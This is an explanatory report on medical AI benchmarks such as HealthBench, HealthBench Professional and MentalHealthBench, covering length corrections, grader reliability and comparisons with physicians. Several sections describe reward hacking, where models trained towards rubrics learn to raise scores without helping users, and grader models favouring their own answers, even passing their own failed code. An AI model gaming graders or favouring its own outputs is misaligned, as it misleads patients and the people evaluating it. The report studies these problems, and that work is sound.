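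Consensus is also no longer much use for ranking OpenAI's own models. The company's last four Instant models scored between 94.6 and 95.2, and the oldest scored highest.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States, and released a new benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with it. The benchmark's 525 tasks cover consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. A task might involve thinking through a difficult case, drafting a referral letter or summarising studies of a treatment.

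The scoring still relies on physicians' rubrics. The main change is the source of the conversations. Physicians wrote the new ones themselves while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, whereas language models wrote many of the original ones. For the project, 190 physicians in 50 countries reviewed 15,079 candidate examples. At least three physicians checked each task in the final set.

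OpenAI made the set difficult on purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. The hardest conversations are also 3.5 times as common in the set as they were among the candidate conversations it was drawn from. This leaves future models room to improve, but it makes the score a poor guide to everyday performance.

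Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in ten is very hard, and that a model scores 30% on those and 80% on the others. Its average is 75%. If the very hard ones become 3.5 times as common, they make up 35% of the test, and the model's average falls to 62.5%. A clinician who took 62.5% as the model's average on an ordinary day's conversations would underestimate the model.

The launch results also depended on whether OpenAI tested the model alone or as part of a product. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds features such as a search of medical literature. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of this 11-point difference comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the benchmark's design. Either way, the full product's score doesn't apply to the same model without those tools.

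By July 2026, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 60.5 with a correction for length, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results. The site warns that this score is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models, because the scoring differs.

HealthBench Professional is less relevant to the public than the original HealthBench. Clinicians can often spot an implausible drug dose and usually know what information to include in a question, but most patients can't do either. A high score is evidence that a model can help people with medical training, but a different test is needed to find out whether it is safe for people without that training.

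### MentalHealthBench

Mental health makes up a small part of HealthBench, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a model handles it. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations among HealthBench's 5,000. Over a quarter of them concerned depression after childbirth. By the percentages in the paper, only about 15 involved a suicidal crisis, five an eating disorder and three psychosis. In August 2026, another group of researchers published *HealthBench-Psych*, a mental health subset of HealthBench, because general benchmarks often don't report results by specialty.

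OpenAI released a separate test, MentalHealthBench, the following month. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and measured success with broad criteria fixed in advance. The focus on emergencies left out more ordinary conversations, such as ones about a difficult relationship or everyday stress.

MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations, in which the users are adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% of the conversations are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. With roughly 340 emergencies, MentalHealthBench covers crises far more thoroughly than HealthBench did, although its stated purpose was to look beyond them.

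More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. As in HealthBench, a criterion can be worth from −10 to 10 points. They looked for several qualities that wouldn't be relevant in a test about lab results, including empathy, respect for the user's autonomy, and helping people check their beliefs against reality. Checking beliefs matters because a chatbot that sympathetically agrees with a delusion can make it worse.

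OpenAI also consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, but only about the non-acute conversations. Its researchers concluded that these users' views complement professional judgement but cannot replace it on clinical and safety matters. That conclusion is sensible, because people who have sought comfort from a chatbot are well placed to judge whether a reply feels cold but may not recognise a missed warning sign.

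The rubrics are shorter than HealthBench's, with 5,262 criteria in total, or 4.3 per conversation instead of 9.7. Each decision by the grader, including each mistake, therefore changes a conversation's score more than twice as much on average. The grader is GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and OpenAI collected four replies per model. Diario TI does not regard the scores as independent clinical validation and advises caution because the same company designed the test, chose the grader and published the results.

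The best score OpenAI reported was 57.3%. Its researchers found that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. They also warned that the mix of topics doesn't match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT, so 57.3% is not an estimate of how well the chatbot handles a typical mental health conversation. The score also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5 Instant's 51.4 on HealthBench, which covers health in general, because the two tests use different conversations, rubrics and graders.

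## What moves a HealthBench score besides medical quality

Two replies can contain equally good medical advice and still get different HealthBench scores because one is longer or different language models graded them. A developer can also train a model on rubrics like the ones in the test. Any of these can shift a score by several points, which is a lot when OpenAI's last four Instant models score within 2 points of one another.

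### Longer answers

A longer reply has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria. If a user asks whether to stop a new blood-pressure tablet, the physicians who wrote the rubric might reward a list of warning signs or advice on standing up slowly. A reply that includes both can earn the points in either case. The extra text loses points only if it meets a negative criterion.

In the May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI acknowledged that long answers can "artificially increase scores" without making a model safer or more useful. It also pointed out that a longer answer may be better if the additional information is valuable. The company now corrects for length. Its researchers ran several OpenAI models at different verbosity settings and used the results to estimate how the score changes with length. The correction is a straight line:

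adjusted score = raw score − d × (average length − 2,000) / 500

A reply loses points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 (about 330 English words), and a reply under 2,000 gains points at the same rate. The rate depends on the test.

| Test | Deduction per extra 500 characters | Total deduction at 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
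| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Consensus barely reacts to length, presumably because models already meet nearly all of its criteria.

On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant had a raw score of 40.7 and wrote 2,775 characters on average. The length adjustment deducts 1.47 points per 500 characters above the neutral length of 2,000, so the extra 775 characters lowered the score by 2.3 points, to 38.4.

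The length correction raises the score of a model that writes briefly. LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol, whose responses average 1,751 characters, with a HealthBench Hard score of 31.1 before the correction and 33.1 after it. The correction also erased GPT-5.1 Instant's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.3 Instant on HealthBench.

Adjusting for length lowers the scores of wordier models far more. When Anthropic applied OpenAI's method to Claude Opus 5, the model's score fell from 67.1 to 57.8 on HealthBench and from 73.4 to 59.8 on HealthBench Professional. The formula implies that its replies averaged about 3,600 characters on the first test and 6,600 characters, or roughly 1,100 words, on the second.

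Both companies publish the raw score next to the adjusted one, which is helpful because the right size of the correction is debatable. OpenAI estimated it from its own models, and another company's models may gain more or less from an extra paragraph. The formula also penalizes a useful warning as much as filler of the same length.

The length correction removes the average benefit of wordiness, but a model that has learned what physicians tend to put in rubrics can still gain points with short, well-aimed additions. In the invented rubric for the tablet question, naming the warning signs earned 5 of 20 possible points, or 25%. A 100-character sentence that names them lowers the HealthBench score by 0.6 points through the correction, so adding it raises the score on average if there is more than a 2.4% chance that the rubric asks for it.

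The scores OpenAI published in 2025 have no such correction. The company has also since updated its implementation of HealthBench, and it warns that recomputed scores for older models may differ from those in earlier system cards. Comparing o3's 60% from May 2025 with GPT-5.5 Instant's 51.4 from May 2026 therefore gives very weak evidence about which model is better.

Length may well account for part of the largest gains of that period, but it is unlikely to account for most of them. If length alone explained the 28 points between GPT-4o and o3, o3's replies would have to be about 4,700 characters longer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal, describes progress on HealthBench Hard from 0% with GPT-4o to 40%, which by the same arithmetic would take about 5,100 additional characters. Length could much more easily explain a lead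 of 2 or 3 points from 2025, since 500 extra characters could produce it.

### How reliable the grader is

OpenAI makes both the tests and the models that grade the answers. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. HealthBench Professional uses a newer model, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the physicians' side of this comparison, 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The paper cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. F1 combines how often a grader is right when it gives a verdict and how many of the replies that deserve that verdict it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", and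 a perfect grader would get 1. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 is far from perfect as a grader, but so are physicians when judged against each other. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% both among physicians and between physicians and the model. Physicians who assessed the same reply against the same criterion reached different verdicts in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 30.0% for criteria about asking for context and 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals.

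Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between individual physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations could reduce the disagreement, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation.

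The comparison covers just the 34 criteria of the Consensus set, so GPT-4.1 could be better or worse at the rest of the benchmark.

Language models have consistent preferences for particular companies' models, and these don't cancel out over tens of thousands of grading decisions as random errors mostly do. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the HealthBench questions and grade all the answers, including their own. HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five graders from different model families as the reference. They then calculated how far each grader departed from that reference when grading each model, after subtracting the grader's general leniency or strictness.

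When grading, GPT-5 favored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100. The small model Gemma 3 4B favored its own by 10.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no preference. The bias was stronger for negative criteria than for positive ones, and it was also stronger for communication, global health and emergency referrals. The stronger bias on negative criteria is a problem for a health test because those criteria include the penalties for harmful advice.

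A flat deduction of 4 or 5 points from OpenAI's results would be wrong, because GPT-4.1, the official grader, was not one of the 12, and graders did not always favour their own company's models. GPT-5 marked gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, slightly too low, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured GPT-5 slightly more than itself. The bias also matters less when OpenAI compares its own models with each other, since all of them may benefit from it.

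Models' bias toward their own answers persisted even when every criterion had an objectively right answer. On a programming test where code either passes or fails, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The corresponding ratio on HealthBench was 1.5. On a test of following instructions, using a panel of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

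Newer models have the same tendency. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, write medical conversations and grade them. As a group, the models ranked their own conversations higher than outside graders did, whether the conversations had two turns or eight. Longer responses also generally got better ratings. The result is also relevant to MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's newest health test, because GPT-5.6 Sol grades it.

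### Running the test again

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. It gives every model the same conversations, with no tools or extra instructions. Each model answers the HealthBench questions once and the HealthBench Professional questions four times. The company applies OpenAI's length correction and also publishes the raw score and the average response length.

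These runs test all developers' models under the same conditions, which is better than comparing figures from different system cards. But Artificial Analysis kept OpenAI's graders to match the original set-up, so any bias in GPT-4.1 also affects these results. For its own test of reasoning over long medical records, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 as graders. The same panel could grade HealthBench, but the scores would then be harder to compare with OpenAI's.

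*Health-SCORE* (2026) changed the grader from GPT-4.1 to OpenAI's o3. With GPT-5 providing the answers, the score on each of HealthBench's five axes changed by less than 1 point. Accuracy, for example, went from 64.4% to 65.0%. This eases concerns about random error and quirks specific to GPT-4.1, but less so about favouritism, because OpenAI made both graders and the model they were grading.

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8, one of its own models, grade Claude Opus 5's answers instead of using an OpenAI grader. It averaged five runs, which reduces random error but not bias. Claude Opus 5 has an adjusted HealthBench score of 57.8 from the Claude grader, and GPT-5.5 Instant has 51.4 from OpenAI's own test. Nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the gap comes from differences in the answers. To find out, someone would have to give both sets of answers to both graders, and preferably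 to a third from another company.

### Training towards the rubric

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it put all the test data and evaluation methods on GitHub, according to The Decoder. This allowed Artificial Analysis to repeat the test, and Borgohain and Mariathas to study the physicians' disagreements. It also allows any developer to train on the questions or study what the rubrics reward.

A developer can benefit from this without copying the test. In a common training method, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns what the grader rewards. Ideally that is good medical advice, but the model may also learn to raise its score in ways that don't help the user, which researchers call reward hacking.

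*Judging the Judges* (2026) provides a way to see some of this happening. Its researchers trained models using rubrics and various graders, then scored their answers to 3,931 English HealthBench questions with GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family, score the same answers again. These are the results for the models that had a single grader during training:

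| Grader during training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | −5.1 |

All the scores fell when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading, so it is probably a somewhat stricter grader. But the models trained with a GPT grader fell the most, which suggests that they had partly learned to write answers that GPT graders in particular score highly. The model trained with GPT-4o was 2.6 points ahead of the one trained with Qwen when a GPT model graded them, but half a point behind when GLM did. The overall ranking stayed similar, though, and a model trained with a combination of graders came first with both.

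*Health-SCORE* reports that when its criteria guided a system's answers, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.6%, while context awareness rose from 22.5% to 49.7%. The larger gain could be a great improvement for users, because a chatbot that asks about new medicines before explaining someone's dizziness is giving better care. But the model may only have learned to add a routine question to every reply, and the score would be the same.

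*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an answer that satisfies one rubric also does well on another rubric for the same question. For 105 HealthBench questions, the researchers had AI models write new rubrics, then had GPT-5.6 Terra minimally edit its own answers to meet every new criterion. They measured the net reduction in the number of physicians' criteria failed, as a share of those the original answer had failed. If the original answer failed four of the physicians' criteria and the edited version failed three, the share would be 25%.

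Editing answers to meet rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B did not improve their scores on the physicians' rubric. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the improvement was small but statistically significant. Edits that made an answer fail the AI-written rubric, however, also made it do substantially worse on the physicians' rubric. A bad answer may easily lose points on both rubrics, even if they reward different additions. AI-written rubrics therefore seem more useful for detecting a decline than as a target for training. Improving an answer on the physicians' rubric did not reliably improve it on the AI-written one either. So a rise in HealthBench scores may partly reflect a closer fit to HealthBench's own criteria, although a second group of physicians would probably agree with the first more than these AI models did.

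The way OpenAI works with physicians makes such a fit more likely. Its physician network reviews model outputs, identifies failures, helps define how the models should behave and develops the evaluation criteria, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. If nobody in the network thinks to ask whether a dizzy user drives for a living, the models may not learn to ask, and they won't lose points on the test for failing to.

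OpenAI can reasonably reply that teaching normally works this way, since in medical schools, too, the same profession sets the curriculum and writes the exams. The company wants its models to notice when they need more context, explain uncertainty without false confidence and help people understand when to seek care. If the rubrics describe those qualities well, a model trained towards them becomes a better adviser. Hundreds of physicians contributed to HealthBench, so it also depends less on one person's taste than most exams do.

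This defence holds to the extent that the rubrics capture what patients need, and OpenAI could test that. It could ask physicians who have never worked with the company to write new rubrics for a sample of the 5,000 conversations, keep those rubrics out of training, and publish each model's scores on the sample under both the original and new rubrics.

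## Comparisons between chatbots and physicians

A HealthBench score of 60% is easier to interpret next to a physician's score, so developers have asked physicians to do some of the same tasks as a baseline. OpenAI has announced three times since May 2025 that its models outperformed physicians, and Microsoft has announced it once. The physicians worked under very different conditions each time.

| Comparison | What the physicians did | Help they could use | Judge |
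|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, May 2025 | Wrote chat replies | None, or a model's reply to edit | GPT-4.1, with rubrics |
| HealthBench Professional, April 2026 | Answered tasks in their own specialty | The web | GPT-5.4, with rubrics |
| OpenAI's panel, June 2026 | Wrote chat replies | The internet, but no AI | Other physicians |
| Microsoft's MAI-DxO, June 2025 | Diagnosed difficult hospital cases | None | o3, with the published diagnosis |

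### HealthBench in 2025

For the first HealthBench, some physicians wrote replies from scratch and others edited a model's reply. The Decoder reports that the replies written from scratch scored lowest, while physicians who edited replies from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' replies.

Physicians who improved a model's reply by editing it must have noticed something it lacked. This makes it less likely that the models scored higher simply because they knew more medicine. Physicians who wrote from scratch may have scored low partly because they wrote less.

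Doctors tend to write briefly. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians wrote reference answers that averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. According to *MedRealMM* (2026), the Chinese consultation platform JD Health limits the length of each message to keep physicians concise, so the benchmark's rubrics also include a length limit. OpenAI did not correct its 2025 scores for length. At the rate it uses now, a 94-word reply would gain about 8.6 points, although that rate may not hold for replies this short.

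GPT-4.1 also graded the physicians' replies and its own. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, which is a more basic limitation.

### HealthBench Professional in April 2026

The next baseline was more generous to the physicians. They answered tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web, according to TechTarget. The Decoder gives these scores:

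| Who answered | Score | Lead over physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the physicians by 15.3 points in the clinical workspace but by only 4.4 points on its own, so more than two thirds of its lead depended on the workspace. OpenAI's headline claim was about GPT-5.4 in that workspace, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. A hospital that builds its own software on GPT-5.4 can't assume the same advantage.

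A lead of 4.4 points is also small enough that the choice of grader could affect it. GPT-5.4 graded its own answers here, and Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 favoured its own HealthBench answers by 4.6 points. They compared models with other models, so the bias could be smaller or larger when the comparison is with a human writer.

Physicians had less reason to object to one narrower measure. In 355 examples, three independent doctors had each named the right sources for an answer, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than the physicians it was compared with. Citing the right sources is useful, and a product with a built-in search of medical literature should be good at it.

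Newer models beat the physician baseline even without the product. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models and used GPT-5.4 as the grader, so favouritism towards its own models can hardly explain Claude Fable 5's 17-point lead over the physicians.

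The physicians' score of 43.7 dates from April, however. Developers have since had months to study the test and improve their models, while nobody has retested the physicians. Some of the models' growing lead may come from fitting the rubrics more closely, but a gap of almost 20 points probably includes a good deal of real improvement.

### The June 2026 panel

OpenAI's June comparison used human graders instead of an automatic one. Physicians wrote replies to health conversations that OpenAI described as representative, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how much they would help someone make a health decision.

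GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, scored higher than the physicians on all five measures. Its highest score was 89.9%, for instruction following, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. The panel also found fewer failures in its replies than in the physicians', such as missing warning signs, ignoring local healthcare, or not asking for context.

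The physician panel's judgement is better evidence than a rubric score in one important respect, because a physician can recognise a good or dangerous reply that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate. But OpenAI did not report how many physicians were on the panel, whether they knew which replies came from a model, or how long the replies were. Even without labels, an experienced reader can often recognise a chatbot's style.

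Length can influence human raters as well as automatic graders. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong and Chua, 2024), 188 people rated replies to complaints that patients had sent to a hospital. ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's 76, and ChatGPT's got much higher ratings. Among the staff's replies, longer ones were rated higher. ChatGPT's replies got high ratings at any length, so length can't fully explain the difference, but brevity may well have lowered the staff's ratings. These were complaints rather than medical questions, and most physicians on a panel would presumably be less influenced by length.

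Patel, a physician who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, finds the June result suspicious. He argues that if doctors with unlimited time and the internet lose to a language model, either the method favours the model or the panel measured the wrong thing, most likely communication rather than clinical reasoning. Another possibility is that the model's replies were better. Accuracy was one of the five criteria, and a missed warning sign is a clinical failure however well the reply is written. Patel's objection to the setting is stronger, since the panel judged single written replies and nobody had to act on them.

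### Why GPT-5.5 Instant won in June and lost on HealthBench Professional

In May, a month before the panel's results showed GPT-5.5 Instant outperforming physicians, OpenAI published a score of 38.4 for the same model on HealthBench Professional, 5.3 points below the physicians' score. The model's score before the correction for length, 40.7, was also below theirs.

The two comparisons used different questions, physicians and judges, so their results do not necessarily conflict. HealthBench Professional consists of clinicians' tasks chosen to be hard for models, while the panel used representative health conversations. The HealthBench physicians worked in their own specialty, but OpenAI did not mention any such matching in June. It ruled out AI use by the physicians in June, whereas its description of the HealthBench baseline mentions only web access. A language model counted rubric points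 for HealthBench Professional, while physicians gave their own ratings in the panel's comparison.

The choice of questions could be enough to reverse the order. Here is the invented model from the earlier example about very hard conversations, now with equally invented physicians beside it:

| | Most conversations | Very hard conversations | Average with 10% very hard | Average with 35% very hard |
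|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 30 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Physicians | 70 | 60 | 69 | 66.5 |

The model leads by 6 points on the ordinary mix and trails by 4 on the difficult one, though neither the model nor the physicians have changed. It is unclear whether this happened with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI could find out by having the June panel judge the HealthBench Professional answers without knowing who wrote them.

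The June result is probably more relevant to members of the public, because its questions were closer to the ones they ask. The HealthBench Professional result is a reason for caution about the hardest cases, where a free user may be getting worse answers than a specialist with time to look things up would give.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

MAI-DxO is a research system for diagnosis rather than a public chatbot. In June 2025, Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that the system solved up to 85.5% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 20% for experienced physicians.

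*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies each finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful.

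The diagnostician has to decide what to ask, a skill that exam questions don't test. MAI-DxO decides by having one language model play five doctors. For example, one argues against the leading diagnosis and another looks for cheaper tests.

| Who diagnosed | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
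| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 accounts for most of the lead over the physicians, since it reached 78.6% by itself. Microsoft's system mainly made o3 cheaper to use. On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, most of the lead came from the product rather than the model.

Microsoft also claimed that its system cost less than the physicians. This is true of the version that scored 79.9%, but the version that scored the headline figure of 85.5% cost more than twice as much as the physicians.

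The physicians were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, which Microsoft had set aside while developing the system. The AI systems tended to do better on these cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases did not inflate their lead.

The rules put the physicians at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, medical websites or AI so that they could not find the published cases online. That was a fair concern, but the ban also took away tools that doctors rely on. The physicians had no time limit, but they were asked to complete as many cases as possible and spent 11.8 minutes on each.

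Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the test denied physicians textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The first objection is stronger. The best of the 21 solved 41% of the cases, so adding another hundred generalists under the same rules would be unlikely to close the gap, but a hospital team with specialists and a library might. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a team would be a fairer comparison, and they accept that a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist.

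The judge was o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, but physicians at Microsoft largely agreed with its marking. They re-marked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones, and disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112. In four of those, o3 had been too strict.

Everyone in the 304 cases was seriously or unusually ill, which is a bigger problem for any conclusion about ordinary patients. Nori and colleagues point out that they could not measure false alarms because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. A system that suspected a rare disease whenever a patient reported dizziness might do well on these cases but cause much needless worry and testing among the public.

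In later studies, published in *Nature* in June 2026, Google's AMIE and a German system called MIRA matched physicians in some respects and beat them in others. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that the patients in these studies were also all simulated and communicated only by text. AMIE also outperformed physicians on difficult questions about medication, according to Nature Asia (2026), but its developers think it needs more work before clinical use.

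### From a better reply to a better doctor

Taken at face value, the best of these results mean that a model can write a better reply than a physician, or solve a difficult written case more often, but not that it is a better doctor. A doctor who sees a dizzy patient can measure their blood pressure lying down and standing up, change the prescription, and check a week later whether it helped. In their own announcement, King and Nori similarly describe doctors' roles as much broader than diagnosis and mention building trust with patients and families.

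Physicians may also lose points because they don't write with a rubric in mind. Suppose a doctor answers the earlier question about the new blood-pressure tablet: "The tablet is probably making you dizzy. Keep taking it, and call the doctor who prescribed it tomorrow." On the invented rubric for that question, this reply earns 6 points for the explanation and 5 for the referral, or 55% of the total. It loses the rest because it doesn't list warning signs or suggest standing up slowly. In person, the doctor would probably have asked about fainting instead of listing it as a warning sign. But a patient reading the reply at home needs to know that fainting is urgent, so the rubric is a fair test of the reply even though the score understates the doctor's ability.

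OpenAI's models have had far more training in this kind of writing than doctors have. According to OpenAI, physicians working with the company had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by June 2026. Many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench, a company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review for its article *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. The product and the test therefore probably reflect similar ideas of a good reply, which a doctor used to short notes and face-to-face conversations may not share.

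Other features of the tests favoured the physicians. Both HealthBench tests lean towards questions that are hard for language models but not necessarily for doctors, which puts the models at a disadvantage. The physicians were also specialists with unlimited time to research their written answers, and very few patients can get that kind of help.

Many people can't get an answer from a doctor when they want one. In The Straits Times' *Doctors, this is why our patients are using ChatGPT*, a physician describes asking their own doctor to discuss disappointing blood tests and being told to book another appointment. They used ChatGPT instead, and its replies included questions about their daily life and a suggestion to take short walks after meals. Their results later improved, though one patient's improvement could have many causes. The physician adds that many patients, unlike doctors, don't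 know when to ignore the chatbot.

For someone in that position, a chatbot could be worth using even if physicians answered every question better. A chatbot's reply could also be better than a physician's and still do harm, if the person asking never mentioned the new tablet and decided not to call anyone because the answer sounded confident.

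## How scores are presented when health products launch

Most people who see a HealthBench score do so because OpenAI is releasing something. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the company made at least eight releases that featured health prominently, citing some evidence of medical quality with each.

| Date | Release | Who could use it | Evidence cited | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
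| August 2025 | GPT-5 | All ChatGPT users | 46.2% on HealthBench Hard | Does not replace a medical professional |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health | A small group of early users | HealthBench, with no score | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and other organisations | Part of HealthBench Consensus, and a study in clinics | Clinicians stay in charge |
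| April 2026 | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Verified US clinicians | 59.0 on HealthBench Professional; 99.6% of responses safe and accurate | Does not replace clinicians' judgement |
| June 2026 | Health improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant | All free users | A combined health score, a physician panel, and 71% fewer replies with flagged factual problems | None in the main text |
| July 2026 | Health in ChatGPT | US adults | Better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, with no score | Can make mistakes; does not replace professionals |
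| September 2026 | Connection to patient records | Organisations using ChatGPT for Healthcare | 99.1% of 4,363 ratings safe | Clinicians and staff review the output |
| November 2026 | Agents that operate healthcare software | Organisations, developers and US clinicians | 99% of 325 tasks safe | Clinicians sign off drafts |

The evidence differs from row to row, so readers cannot follow one measure across all eight launches. The figures near 99% measure something different from a HealthBench score and come from tests that are much easier to pass.

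### GPT-5 and its 46.2%

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it named health as one of ChatGPT's three most common uses, along with writing and coding. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-5 as the company's best model yet for health questions. OpenAI lists the model's HealthBench Hard score with results in mathematics and coding, then adds that "those gains show up in everyday use".

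HealthBench Hard can't establish this, because OpenAI chose its conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI did have some evidence from more ordinary questions. With web search on, GPT-5's replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. The prompts covered all subjects, so the improvement in health could have been larger or smaller.

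A language model identified those errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people who independently checked the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did, so the 45% may be more reliable than the 75% agreement suggests.

OpenAI measured GPT-5's 46.2% score at high reasoning effort, which it called the upper bound of what a user might experience. In ChatGPT, software sent only some questions to the slower reasoning model, and free users who reached their limit got a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. A free user who asked about dizziness may well have got a reply from a lower-scoring model.

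At the launch event, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described HealthBench as "an evaluation that we created with 250 physicians on real-world tasks" (HLTH, 2025). OpenAI's written announcement used the phrase "realistic scenarios", which is more accurate because language models wrote many of the benchmark's conversations. In the announcement, OpenAI also advised people to treat ChatGPT as a partner for understanding results and preparing questions for their doctors.

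The score is of little use for judging later models because OpenAI has since changed its implementation of the test. In July 2026, the company called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest model yet for health, but the model scored only 31.1 on HealthBench Hard before any correction for length.

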